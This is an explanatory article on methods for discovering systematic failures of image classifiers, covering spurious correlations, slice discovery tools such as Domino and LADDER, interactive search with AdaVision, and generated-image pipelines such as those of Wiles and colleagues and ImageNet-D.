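# Finding Systematic Failures of Vision Models with Language and Generated Images

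## What a systematic failure is and how language helps to find one

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cow", "minivan" or "fly". Engineers train it on labelled photographs until its answers mostly match the labels, then test it on photographs outside the training set. Its error rate is the share of test photographs it labels wrongly. Researchers trained many classifiers in this literature on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 classes, and they usually quote one error rate for all the classes together.

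That figure is an average, and a classifier can have a good average while failing on nearly every picture of a particular kind. The standard example is a cow on a beach. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran pictures of cows through Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service. For a cow in an alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore", which were presumably all accurate but left out the cow.

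The paper's main experiment used a larger set of pictures from camera traps, which are fixed cameras that fire when an animal walks past. Beery and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures from ten locations in the American Southwest, then tested it on pictures from those ten and from nine others. With empty frames left out, it mislabelled 19% of the pictures from familiar locations and 41% of those from new ones, although the mix of animals was similar. Cropping each picture to the animal lowered the error rates to about 8% and 20%, but the rate for new locations was still more than twice as high.

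The likely cause is a spurious correlation between a class and a feature that appears with it in the training photographs but isn't part of what defines it. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) explains this with camels and cows. If every training camel stands on sand and every training cow on grass, a classifier can do well in training by relying on the ground, but it will then misclassify a cow on sand. The same problem occurs in medicine. *Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen et al., 2024) cites earlier work on classifiers for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), which tend to rely on the chest drain that doctors insert to treat the condition. Such a classifier would do worst on patients who haven't been treated yet.

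A *subgroup*, which some papers call a slice, is the set of images of one class that share stated attributes, such as cows on a beach. A *systematic failure* is a raised error rate on a group of images that share a feature people can describe. Errors scattered over unrelated images do not qualify, however many there are. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues, 2023) requires that the classifier have a high probability of error on the group and that a large share of the group have a concept in common that a human would recognise.

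Ordinary test sets are poor at exposing these failures because the subgroups are often rare. Suppose one cow photograph in 500 shows a beach. A random test set with 100 cow photographs will then contain no beach cows about four times in five. The classifier is also more likely to fail on a rare subgroup because it had few such pictures to learn from. Metzen and colleagues add that a subgroup can be rare in the training data but common once the classifier is used elsewhere.

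### From altered pixels to conditions in words

Interest in describable failures grew partly out of research on *adversarial examples*, which are images altered slightly to make a model fail. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took an image x that a classifier f labelled correctly and searched for the smallest change r to its pixels such that f(x + r) = l, where l was a wrong label of their choosing. For every network they studied, they found changes that a person could hardly see, and one of their figures shows various pictures that the classifier labels "ostrich" after the change. Such examples prove that a model can be fooled, but they can't be used to identify a real-world condition that a driver or a radiologist could be warned about. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) made this complaint in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability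 Tools* and looked for visible features instead. They adjusted the internal values of an image generator until it drew patches that made the classifier label bees as flies. The patches contained coloured circles, which suggested that a traffic light might have the same effect. Pasting one into a photograph of a bee moved the classifier from 55% confidence in "bee" to 97% in "fly". However, a person still had to look at the patches and guess which features mattered. Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, judged results of this kind hard to understand and used a model to write the description instead.

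### Four tools

A *text-to-image model* generates pictures from a written prompt. Most current ones are diffusion models. Developers add noise to pictures and train a network to remove it. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes the noise step by step. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) describes the design behind Stable Diffusion, a widely used generator. The network works on a compressed version of the image, which saves a great deal of computation, and "cross-attention" layers let the prompt influence each step. Testers can use a generator to produce hundreds of images of scenes that are scarce in photographs, such as cows on beaches, though some may not match the prompt.

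A *captioning model* works in the other direction, from picture to words. Wiles and colleagues guided one called Flamingo with three example images, each with a short handwritten description of the subject, its position and its surroundings. For one misclassified picture of a fly, the caption mentioned a blurred background, a fly in focus, a yellow flower and the colour green. The error might be due to any of these details or to something else.

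A *language model* writes text, and its training text contains a lot of general knowledge about what makes things hard to see. In *GH-ESD*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues at Apple (2025) give such a model a short description of a task and ask for plausible failure scenarios. For bicycle detection, their examples include "bicycle lying on the ground" and "bicycle at night". To find which pictures fit each phrase, they use a *vision-language model*, which accepts pictures as well as text and can answer questions about the pictures.

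The remaining tool is a *joint embedding space*, a vector space in which matching images and texts lie close together. The usual one comes from CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet and described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021). CLIP has one encoder that turns an image into a vector and another that does the same for a text. Training uses batches of N pairs. For every possible pairing of an image with a text in the batch, the program computes the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. It then adjusts both encoders to raise this similarity for the N true pairs and lower it for the N² − N false ones. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, which gives more than a billion false pairings per batch.

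Once trained, CLIP can classify a picture without labelled examples by embedding the picture and the name of each class, then choosing the nearest name. On ImageNet, this matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a standard classifier trained on the labelled photographs. A tester can compare embeddings in the same way to find photographs that fit "a cow on a beach", or the phrase that best fits a cluster of errors. A few methods even use text vectors in place of image vectors, despite the *modality gap*, a roughly constant offset between the two kinds of vector.

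### The test and a worked example

All these tools serve to propose or check a *failure description*, a phrase such as "on a flower" that might name the condition under which a model fails. Wiles and colleagues state the check as an inequality, and most other methods use some version of it. Let y be the true class, z the description, and f(x) the label that the classifier gives to image x. Then z describes a failure on class y if

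P( f(x) ≠ y | z, y ) > P( f(x) ≠ y | y ).

The left side is the error rate on images of the class that fit the description. The right side is the *baseline failure rate*, the error rate on images of the class when the tester specifies nothing else. The baseline includes cows on beaches, but they barely change it if the attribute is rare. A narrower version counts only one particular wrong label on both sides, and can be used to test, for example, whether flowers make the classifier mislabel more flies as bees.

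The test has three steps: propose a description, produce test cases, and measure. In an invented example, a tester suspects that a classifier fails on cows "on a beach". She uses a text-to-image model to generate 200 images from the prompt "a realistic photograph of a cow" and 200 from "a realistic photograph of a cow on a beach", then runs all 400 through the classifier.

| Invented example | Images | Errors | Error rate |
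|---|---|---|---|
| Cow, nothing further specified | 200 | 10 | 5% |
| Cow on a beach | 200 | 38 | 19% |

The error rate rises by 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8 to 20 points, so chance is a poor explanation. If she had generated only 20 pictures of each kind and found four errors among the beach pictures and one among the others, the ratio of errors would be about the same, but chance alone would put at least four of the five errors among the beach pictures about one time in six.

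In the fly case, Wiles and colleagues tested each sentence of the caption separately and then dropped adjectives, which reduced the description to "it is on a flower". On generated images, a ResNet-50 mislabelled 0.48% of flies at baseline and 4.11% of flies on flowers. The share mislabelled as "bee" rose about 500-fold, from 0.0014% to 0.72%, but this error was still rare even on flowers. Measuring the baseline rate for "bee" took about 1.4 million generated images, because Wiles and colleagues kept sampling until they had 20 flies labelled as bees.

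Any gap, however small, satisfies the inequality. Zhang and colleagues note that the usual practice is therefore to report a subgroup only if its error rate exceeds the overall rate by more than a threshold τ, but they object that thresholds are hard to choose. Some pictures also have no clear right answer. A cow in thick fog, for example, may be unrecognizable to any classifier or human. Metzen and colleagues therefore define the quantity of interest as the classifier's expected loss on a subgroup minus the loss that would remain even with perfect knowledge of the class probabilities. They cannot measure the second term, so they choose subgroups in which the class should be unambiguous and treat that term as zero. The inequality also shows only an association. If the generator tends to draw beach cows small and far away, the errors may come from the distance rather than the beach.

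### What divides the methods

Researchers disagree about which images to test on. According to *LADDER* (2024), Domino places existing data in a joint image-text space, sorts them into groups with a statistical mixture model and then captions the groups. A strong argument for testing on real photographs is that they are the kind of picture the classifier will be used on, and no generator has distorted them. Metzen and colleagues reply that the method needs a labelled collection that already contains the rare cases. They call this unrealistic, since systematic failures are most likely in those cases, so they generate images instead. Other testers edit existing photographs to change as little as possible besides the attribute being tested.

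Methods also differ in who or what proposes the descriptions. Wiles and colleagues caption errors the model has already made, with no prior assumption about what will go wrong. Metzen and colleagues have domain experts choose in advance which combinations of attributes to test, a set they call the *test domain*, and regard the two approaches as complementary. *LADDER* has a language model propose descriptions by reasoning about the classifier's errors. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) trains a questioner by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for questions that a vision-language model gets wrong. The trained questioner found 126 failures, compared with 109 for the best alternative tested.

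Papers differ on what confirms a systematic failure. Wiles and colleagues accept a failure rate above baseline. Zhang and colleagues disagree, because a high error rate in a subgroup can come from pictures that a person or model included by mistake. They require errors to become more frequent as pictures fit the description more closely. *VLTest* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) tests vision-language models by altering both the picture and the question, and compares four cases: neither altered, only the picture, only the question, and both. A failure counts as joint only if neither change produces it alone, and a judge model must first check that the expected answer still holds. This comparison ruled out 22.5% of the candidate joint failures, which is a fair reason to distrust methods that skip it.

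These choices affect three things that determine the value of the approach. *Coverage* is how much of the space of possible failures a search reaches. Wiles and colleagues acknowledge that their method can demonstrate failures but cannot prove that none remain. A *false discovery* is a reported systematic failure that the model does not have, for instance because an image generated from the prompt "cow on a beach" contains no cow. *Transfer to real photographs* is the extent to which failures found on generated images or on texts recur on photographs. If they do not recur, a tester may spend months fixing failures that do not occur on real photographs.

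## Searching real photographs for groups of errors

Suppose a classifier fails to recognise a cow in a photograph of a beach. If the photograph does show a cow, the tester has nothing further to prove. If the picture was generated, she also has to show that the generator drew a recognisable cow, and that the classifier wasn't reacting to some oddity of texture or shape that no camera would produce. This is the best reason for testing on photographs alone. If the photographs come from the place where the classifier will work, a random sample also shows how often a subgroup occurs and how often the classifier fails on it. A 40% error rate matters much more if the subgroup makes up a tenth of all pictures than if it makes up one in a million. Generated pictures don't show how common a subgroup is, because a generator produces as many beach cows as the tester requests.

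Most photographs in a test set come with only a class label, with no record of details such as which cows are on beaches. Researchers call the search for such unrecorded groups *slice discovery*. In *Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) present what they call the first method that also describes the groups in words.

### Grouping photographs by content and error

Domino starts with a labelled validation set, which is a collection of photographs kept out of training, and embeds each photograph with CLIP.

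The program then fits a mixture model, a statistical model that treats the data as coming from several hidden groups and estimates what each group looks like. If it used only the image vectors, it might return "outdoor scenes" or "close-ups" regardless of how the classifier had done on them. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore give the model two further facts about each photograph i: its true label yᵢ and the label ŷᵢ that the classifier predicted. Within a group Sⱼ, the image vectors zᵢ follow a normal distribution around some centre, and the true and predicted labels each have their own probabilities. The program looks for the values that maximise

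Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) · P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ

where P(Sⱼ) is the share of photographs in group j. The last two factors are large when everything in a group has the same true label and the same predicted label, so the fit favours groups that contain a single kind of error. The exponent γ controls how much this counts. At γ = 0 the labels drop out and the program sorts photographs purely by content. If γ is very large, it sorts them by type of error, and the members of a group may have little else in common.

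Domino describes a group by averaging the vectors of its images and subtracting the average vector of the group's most common class. It then compares the result with the text vectors of thousands of candidate phrases and returns the best match. Without the subtraction, the best phrase for a group of images of cows on beaches would probably be "cow".

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on failures they had planted, so they knew which groups it should find. They built 1,235 test cases from photographs of celebrities, ImageNet, chest X-rays and recordings of electrical activity in the brain. In some cases they made a subclass rare, between 1% and 10% of its class. In others they made the class correlate with another attribute, as pneumothorax does with chest drains, or gave part of a class wrong labels. Domino recovered the planted group in 36% of the cases, 12 percentage points more than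 earlier methods. On natural images, its top phrase was the correct name for the group in 35% of the cases with rare subclasses, 41% of those with correlations and 39% of those with wrong labels. The correct name was among its top ten phrases in about half of the natural image cases.

Domino therefore missed nearly two thirds of the failures, even though the data it searched contained examples of them. Some of these misses may not reflect a flaw in Domino, since a trained classifier can have other real weaknesses besides the planted one, so Eyuboglu and colleagues also simulated classifiers whose remaining errors were random. On failures caused by correlations, as in the standard example of the cow on the beach, a crude baseline that sorts photographs by true and predicted label did better than the mixture model. This is probably because a classifier that relies on a correlated attribute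 makes errors that mostly share that attribute already, so further sorting adds little. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that a tool like theirs could give people a false sense of security, and they want testers to keep running standard evaluations on representative data as well.

### Putting a failure into words

Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, use a simpler geometric method. For each class, they train a linear support vector machine (SVM) to find the flat boundary that best separates the CLIP vectors of photographs the classifier labelled correctly from those of photographs it got wrong. The direction of failure is at right angles to this boundary, and the further a photograph lies along it, the harder it should be for the classifier. If the boundary also separates right from wrong on photographs the SVM has not seen, the errors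 follow a consistent pattern; otherwise, they may be scattered.

Jain and colleagues describe the failure in words by finding a caption that lies along the same direction. They start with a general caption r, such as "a photo of a person", and compare it with more specific captions c, such as "a photo of a person with a moustache". For each specific caption, they compute the unit vector (c − r)/‖c − r‖, which represents what that caption adds to the general one. They then pick the caption whose vector points most strongly towards failure.

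They tried this on a classifier trained to label faces "old" or "young" from data with too many old men and young women. Old women and young men made up 33% of the dataset but 89% of the images that the SVM flagged as likely errors. In a second test, they removed most of one subclass from each of 20 broad classes, such as beavers from "aquatic mammals". The correct caption ranked first for 80% of the classes, compared with 20% for a random guess among the five captions.

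Their chest X-ray result is more interesting because nobody had planted the failure. Among patients with no effusion (fluid around the lungs), the SVM flagged images that were darker and blurrier than the others. Many were anterior-posterior X-rays, which are usually less clear than standard ones but can be taken when a patient is too ill to stand. Anterior-posterior X-rays made up 38% of the no-effusion class, 55% of the classifier's errors and 60% of the flagged images. The classifier may therefore have treated the patient's position as a sign of illness.

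The method fits one direction per class, so it finds only the most prominent failure in each class, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge. It also can't describe anything missing from its list of candidate captions.

Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, do without the list. Their method, Bias-to-Text, runs a captioning model on the misclassified photographs of a class and extracts the words that keep recurring. A word such as "bird" will recur in captions of birds whether or not it has anything to do with the errors, so they give each word a a score:

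s(a) = sim(a, misclassified photographs) − sim(a, correctly classified photographs)

Here sim is the average cosine similarity between the word's CLIP vector and those of the photographs. They tested the score on Waterbirds, a dataset in which waterbirds usually appear in front of water and landbirds in front of land. For misclassified waterbirds, "bird" scored close to zero and "bamboo forest" scored 3.61, the highest score among the words they list.

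Kim and colleagues report a correlation of −0.95 between a word's score and the classifier's accuracy on photographs that fit the word. This supports the method less than its size suggests, because they measure that accuracy by how well CLIP similarity to the word separates correct predictions from errors. Both numbers therefore measure the same gap between the similarities for correctly classified photographs and those for misclassified ones. Their retraining experiment is better evidence. They used the keywords to sort photographs into groups and trained a new classifier to do well on the worst group. On Waterbirds, accuracy on that group reached 90.7%, compared with 62.6% after ordinary training and 89.9% with group labels supplied by humans, so the keywords must have picked out roughly the right photographs.

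Bias-to-Text also found failures that nobody had annotated. On Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects from homes with different incomes, an ImageNet classifier had trouble with wardrobes whose captions mentioned "cave", stoves whose captions mentioned "fire", and toilet seats whose captions mentioned "hole", which were squat toilets. On ImageNet, CLIP mistook ants for bees when the caption mentioned a flower, much as the ResNet-50 that Wiles and colleagues tested did with generated flies. Another keyword, for the class "fly", was "bee", but the classifier was right about these pictures, which showed bees that ImageNet had labelled as flies. Using real photographs avoids the question of whether the images are realistic, but someone still has to check that the labels are correct.

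Keywords taken from errors tend to miss failures caused by something absent from the picture, because captions rarely mention what is missing. In the pneumothorax example, a caption is unlikely to mention that the chest drain is absent. *LADDER* therefore looks for what the correctly classified images have and the errors lack. It first learns a mapping from the classifier's internal representation of an image into a joint embedding space. It then subtracts the average for the errors from the average for the correct predictions, and searches a stock of captions or radiology reports for the 100 or 200 sentences closest to the difference. The language model GPT-4o receives only these sentences, not the images. It proposes attributes that the classifier may depend on and writes sentences to test each one. Images that match the test sentences poorly form a candidate group, which counts as a failure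 if its error rate exceeds that of the class by at least 10%.

For pneumothorax, the classifier's accuracy was about 98% on patients with chest tubes and 31% on those without. On medical images, *LADDER* reports a 50% improvement over Domino and one other method in the precision of the groups it found. The language model can also read records that aren't descriptions of images. When the researchers gave it the data stored with a set of mammograms, it helped them find an accuracy gap of 19.5 percentage points between patients aged 70 or over and the rest, and a gap of 10 points between two formats for storing pixel values. A tester who looked only at clusters of similar images could easily miss the second gap. The method depends on good text, however. For chest X-rays, real radiology reports worked better than descriptions written by a model, and many fields have no such reports.

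### When the labelled photographs lack the case

All the methods so far search labelled collections, so they face the objection from Metzen and colleagues that the collection may not contain the rare cases. The objection is nearly as strong when it contains only a handful. The ImageNet validation set has 50 photographs per class, so a classifier that gets 90% of the bananas right leaves only five errors to study, and a better classifier leaves fewer. Five photographs can easily have something in common by chance.

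In *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) search a larger pool of images. Their tool, AdaVision, uses LAION-5B, which contains five billion images with accompanying text. The user enters a topic, such as "stop sign", and CLIP retrieves the images closest to it. AdaVision runs the model under test on these images, and the user marks some of the results as passed, failed or off-topic. An image is off-topic if it doesn't show a stop sign or is unrealistic for the intended use, so a person still has to judge realism even though the images come from the web.

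The next search combines the topic with the failures found so far. AdaVision picks up to three of the marked images, favoring those on which the model was confidently wrong, and takes a weighted average of their vectors. It then searches from a random point on the arc between this average and the vector for "stop sign". If the failures so far were signs covered in snow, the new batch will tend to contain more snowy images. After every round, AdaVision retrains two small classifiers on the user's marks and uses them to put likely failures at the top and likely off-topic images at the bottom. When the user finishes a topic, the language model GPT-3 suggests others, such as unusual places to find a stop sign or conditions that would make one hard to see.

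Gao and colleagues tested the tool on 40 people who had all taken a graduate-level course in machine learning or a related field. Sixteen looked for errors in ViT-H/14, a strong ImageNet classifier, on bananas and brooms. Another 16 tested Google's commercial object detector on bicycles and stop signs, and the remaining eight tested a captioning model on scenes from kitchens and primary schools. Everyone did two rounds in random order, one with the full tool and one with a plain version that searched only by the words of the topic. Each round lasted 15 or 20 minutes.

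With the full tool, people found nearly twice as many failures as with the plain one, and the difference was statistically significant for all three kinds of model. Gao and colleagues counted a topic as a bug once it had produced eight failures for the detector or ten for the other models. Of the 40 users, 28 found at least one bug with the full tool, compared with 16 with the plain one, and 12 found at least two, compared with one. Users also found the search easier, rating its difficulty at 3.05 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.10 for the plain tool. They discovered, for example, that the classifier labelled bananas on kitchen counters "microwave" and that the detector missed stop signs partly hidden by snow. Since both rounds drew on the same five billion images, the improvement must come from the steering and the suggestions. The study doesn't show what share of a model's failures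 anyone found.

In a separate experiment, Gao and colleagues compared AdaVision with Domino on six ImageNet classes. Each method supplied five descriptions per class. For each description, they retrieved new images from LAION-5B, checked the classifier's predictions on the first 50 that matched, and counted a failure when it named an object that wasn't in the picture. They tested two versions of Domino, one that writes descriptions by filling in templates and one that uses a captioning model.

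| Source of the description | Failure rate, ViT-H/14 | Failure rate, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Domino, templates | 8.6% | 20.4% |
| Domino, captioning model | 7.3% | 25.5% |
| AdaVision | 28.5% | 56.9% |

Domino's descriptions raised the failure rate of ViT-H/14 about sixfold compared with the class name alone, which Gao and colleagues scored in the same way, so they would pass the basic test of a systematic failure. Gao and colleagues conclude that Domino's groups are barely harder than the baseline. This is true if the baseline is ViT-H/14's 11.5% error rate on ImageNet's validation photographs, but that rate includes cases where the classifier names a different object that is in the picture.

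Domino's bigger problem is that about 62% of its template descriptions and 33% of its captions made no sense or failed to mention the class. Gao and colleagues excluded these from the failure rates in the table. One of them was "a photo of setup by banana", which nobody could use to collect more pictures. The comparison was also uneven, because Domino had 50 validation photographs per class and no human help, while people using AdaVision spent up to 20 minutes steering the search towards failures in the same collection that later supplied the test images. One of the researchers ran the AdaVision sessions for two of the six classes.

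The failures are probably not specific to LAION-5B. Gao and colleagues also collected images for AdaVision's topics from Google Images, and ViT-H/14 misclassified 23% of them, compared with 27% of those from LAION-5B. Training the classifier further on 600 images from these topics, 20 per topic, cut both error rates to about 9%, while its overall ImageNet accuracy stayed at 88.4%. Such a large improvement on new images would be hard to explain if the original errors had been due to chance.

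Although LAION-5B has five billion images, Gao and colleagues expect it to be a poor source for medical and satellite images. They also note that CLIP retrieves less reliably when a topic involves several objects in particular relations to one another. In their own comparison, they had to drop one of Domino's captions, which described a large banana in the middle of an abandoned building, because they couldn't find a single related image. Any large unlabelled collection could replace LAION-5B, and Gao and colleagues mention that an image generator could too.

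### Naming the attributes first

Domino produces nonsensical phrases partly because it forms groups first and looks for words afterwards. Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025), in *HiBug2*, blame the embedding space, which mixes many attributes, so a cluster seldom corresponds to any one of them. They also cite human evaluations in which people struggled to make sense of such groups. *HiBug2* instead labels every photograph with attributes before grouping them. Each group is then defined by a combination of labels, such as "partly hidden" and "at night", which also serves as its description.

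An earlier method, HiBug, used the same approach. According to Chen and colleagues, it concentrated on the object itself, such as its colour or type, and neglected the surroundings. HiBug2 prompts a GPT model for attributes of the object, the background and the image as a whole, including its lighting and resolution. To find attributes that matter for errors, it prompts the GPT model to describe what distinguishes pairs of photographs from the dataset and what might make two similar classes hard to tell apart. The GPT model then makes a fixed list of values for each attribute, adds any that a sample of the photographs shows to be missing, and assigns every photograph one value per attribute.

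The number of combinations grows quickly. With 20 attributes and four values for each, there are 80 groups with one stated attribute, 3,040 with two and 72,960 with three. Because adding an attribute can never make a group larger, HiBug2 discards any group with fewer than ten photographs, along with every narrower group inside it, and builds longer combinations only from the groups that remain. It also removes any group on which the model does better than on the broader group it came from, since the extra attribute doesn't help to explain the errors. Chen and colleagues report that their search runs 510 times faster than checking every combination and found about 500 groups on which CLIP does badly.

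A minimum of ten photographs per group is low for a search on this scale. If a classifier has an error rate of 10% everywhere, it will get at least three photographs wrong in about 7% of groups of ten. Among 3,000 such groups, around 200 would have at least three times the normal error rate by chance. Chen and colleagues recognise that results from larger groups are more likely to hold on new data. A long list of small groups is best treated as suggestions to check on new photographs.

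HiBug2 also tries to predict failures on combinations that the validation set lacks, partly by replacing one attribute value with another. Chen and colleagues report that classifiers' performance dropped by as much as 64.6% on the predicted groups. That is the largest drop, so it doesn't show how often the predictions are right, but it does suggest that labelled photographs can point to failures outside their own collection. To confirm such a failure, the tester still needs pictures of the missing combination, and she may have to generate them if the scene is as rare as the banana in the abandoned building.

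## Generating images freely and describing what went wrong

Wiles and colleagues, at the AI company DeepMind, wanted to find classifier failures without being limited to those that occur in existing photographs or those a tester thinks of in advance. They had a text-to-image model generate ordinary pictures of a class, picked out the ones the classifier got wrong, and then looked for what those pictures had in common. They found mistakes that few people would think to check for, such as classifying an envelope with a red dot as a ping-pong ball, or a lighthouse on a small island as a submarine. They call the work a proof of concept for finding bugs in an open-ended way.

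### From a bare prompt to a tested description

The search starts with a prompt that names only the class, such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)". A program builds the prompt from the class name and its parent category in WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy. Google's text-to-image model Imagen generates the images, and the classifier labels them.

Wiles and colleagues also use WordNet to decide which errors count. ImageNet has many similar classes, and it rarely matters if a classifier labels a crayfish "American lobster". They therefore count an error only if the classifier's top three labels include neither the true class nor another class with the same WordNet parent. This lenient rule makes their failure rates lower than ordinary error rates would be.

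Researchers can caption the errors one by one, but grouping them first saves work. They sort the images by the wrong label the model gave, then use a pretrained network to group similar ones. If a group mixes errors with different causes, its caption may not fit any of them, and the search will miss a failure. But poor grouping can't create a false failure, because every description still has to raise the failure rate on new images.

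The captioning model, Flamingo, then describes each picture in several short sentences. For each group, the program pools these sentences and builds a joint caption one sentence at a time, each time adding the sentence that makes the caption most probable, according to Flamingo, for all the pictures in the group. The joint caption is only a guess about the cause of the failures.

Wiles and colleagues test this guess by generating new images from the caption. If the failure rate rises above the baseline, they shorten the caption as they did for the fly. Because the caption is in plain language, a user can also type an alternative and measure its failure rate in the same way. The method needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works even on a classifier whose internal workings are secret.

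### Three failures and their cost

In their main experiment, Wiles and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on three randomly chosen classes. For each class they chose one wrong label by hand, then generated images from each prompt until the ResNet-50 had given 20 of them that label.

| Class and added description | Any serious error | Chosen wrong label | Share given that label | Images generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
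| Persian cat | 0.11% | snow leopard | 0.00022% | 9.1 million |
| Persian cat, "the background is green" | 0.64% | snow leopard | 0.0032% | 625,000 |
| Fly | 0.48% | bee | 0.0014% | 1.4 million |
| Fly, "it is on a flower" | 4.11% | bee | 0.72% | 2,800 |
| Crayfish | 0.93% | chainlink fence | 0.00047% | 4.3 million |
| Crayfish, "it is in a net" | 6.31% | chainlink fence | 1.73% | 1,200 |

The fly result is the easiest to explain. "Bee" makes up about 0.3% of the errors at baseline but more than a sixth of those on flowers, presumably because the classifier learned to treat flowers as a sign of bees. The crayfish result is harder to judge. A net looks like a chainlink fence, and Wiles and colleagues suggest that the classifier can't identify the main subject.

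The Persian cat result is weaker. Even with a green background, the classifier made a serious error on fewer than 1% of the cats, and it labelled only about one in 31,000 "snow leopard". The most common mistake was "lynx", which accounted for 87% of the errors at baseline. Wiles and colleagues noticed that the classifier confused the cat with wild animals in general more often when the cat was outdoors.

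Collecting 20 examples of an error with probability p takes about 20/p images, so an error with probability 0.0000022 takes about 9.1 million. The six rows of the table took more than 15 million images. Most of these were needed only because Wiles and colleagues picked the labels by hand. Collecting 20 Persian cats with any serious error would have taken only about 18,000 images. Picking the labels also fits poorly with the aim of not deciding beforehand what to look for. If they had followed the most common error, they would have studied lynxes.

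With only twenty errors, the size of each increase is also uncertain. The reported increase for "snow leopard" is 14-fold, but the data would fit anything from about 8-fold to 27-fold. For flies labelled "bee", the range is about 270-fold to 920-fold, so there was clearly an increase. Wiles and colleagues also repeated the fly and crayfish measurements ten times with smaller samples, and both increases were statistically significant.

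They report 36 further pairs of a true class and a wrong label. In every pair, the description made the wrong label more common, by a factor of between 2 and about 2,260. Robins had the largest factor, with 0.0032% labelled "hummingbird" at baseline and 7.35% when they were flying. Some descriptions concern the surroundings. For example, the share of jeeps labelled "snowplow" rose from 0.30% to 17.86% when they were parked in snow. Others concern the object, as with feather boas, where the share labelled "Maltese dog" rose from 4.59% to 41.67% when they were white and fluffy. The list contains 17.86% three times and 41.67% twice, which suggests the higher rates come from small samples.

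Better classifiers had the same weakness with flies, but to a lesser degree. Wiles and colleagues tested two vision transformers (ViTs), a newer type of network, and found that flowers made one 114 times as likely to label a fly a bee, and the other 13.5 times as likely. Even with flowers, the better of the two made this mistake only about once in 37,000 images.

In small samples, the failures also appeared with two other generators and with pictures from Google Image Search. However, the search for failures missed a worse condition for Persian cats (snow), and some of its generated images showed the wrong object.

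### Large sets of generated failures

Wiles and colleagues also used the pipeline to produce failures in bulk. To save time, they started from captions of ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 real photographs that other researchers had collected because classifiers got them wrong. They generated up to 1,000 images from each caption and kept those the classifier mislabelled, up to a limit per caption. This produced 12,332 failures of a ResNet-50 and 9,536 of a ViT. The search was less open than the original one because it started from photographs already known to be hard.

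To see whether these were quirks of one network, they trained a second ResNet-50 and a second ViT with different random starting values. The new ResNet-50 failed on 78% of the first set, and the new ViT on 77% of the second. Classifiers first trained on ImageNet-21K, a much bigger collection, did better but still failed on 39–53% of the ResNet-50 set and 50–61% of the ViT set. These figures may be somewhat too high, because a picture that doesn't show the object in its prompt will count as a failure for every network.

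The failures would be less surprising if the generated images looked nothing like ImageNet photographs. Wiles and colleagues measured the similarity with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the average and spread of the features a trained network computes for two sets of images, and is lower when the sets are more alike. Measured against ImageNet's test photographs, the ResNet-50 failures scored 48.3, the ViT failures 53.9, and ImageNet-A, a well-known set of hard photographs, 56.6. FID tends to be higher for smaller sets, which would raise ImageNet-A's score, but a second measure without this problem gave the same order. The generated failures are therefore closer to ImageNet than ImageNet-A is, but they still aren't close, since ImageNet's own training photographs scored 2.3.

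For a few of the failures, Wiles and colleagues looked for a cause in the training data. The ViT labelled one generated picture of a mushroom "snail", so they searched ImageNet for the ten training photographs nearest to it in the ViT's internal representation. All ten were of snails and, like the generated picture, showed human skin or grass. The nearest training photographs of mushrooms showed neither. The snail matches are unsurprising, because the representation came from the same network that labelled the picture "snail". The absence of skin and grass from the mushroom photographs is better evidence that the classifier relied on the background.

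Training on some of the failures fixed most of the rest. Wiles and colleagues added 80% of the ViT set to the training data and tested on the other 20%. Accuracy on that 20% rose from 5.6% to 88.1%, while accuracy on ImageNet fell by only about half a percentage point. Imagen generated both parts, and they probably share many captions, so the network may partly have learned to handle Imagen's versions of these scenes.

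### Keeping only images that fool several models

Captioning is the least reliable step in the pipeline when an error is hard to put into words. A tester can skip it by writing the conditions into the prompts from the start. In *ImageNet-D*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) combined 113 object classes with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials, one condition at a time, and used Stable Diffusion to generate pictures such as "a backpack in the wheat field".

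A large CLIP model labelled about 94–96% of these pictures correctly, depending on the type of condition, compared with 75% of ImageNet photographs. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept only pictures that four models (three versions of CLIP and an ordinary ResNet-50) all got wrong. Graduate students then removed bad pictures, and paid workers checked whether they could recognise the object named in the prompt in each remaining picture, or at least whether someone could use the pictured object as one. The final set has 4,835 images, about three quarters of which vary the background.

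Models not used in the selection did badly on this set. A ResNet-101's accuracy fell from 68% on ImageNet to 13%, and one ViT's fell by 60 percentage points. In one example, CLIP labelled a bench in a swimming pool "swimming trunks". Four training techniques that make classifiers more resistant to blur and noise did not help on these images.

The size of the drop is a poor measure of how hard unusual backgrounds are in general, because Zhang and colleagues discarded every picture that any of the four models got right. They measured the effect of this selection in a control experiment, applying it to ordinary ImageNet photographs and testing three models on those that remained.

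| Model | All ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-D | ImageNet photographs selected the same way |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-B/16) | 68.0% | 21.9% | 11.1% |
| LLaVa | 79.3% | 49.7% | 41.4% |
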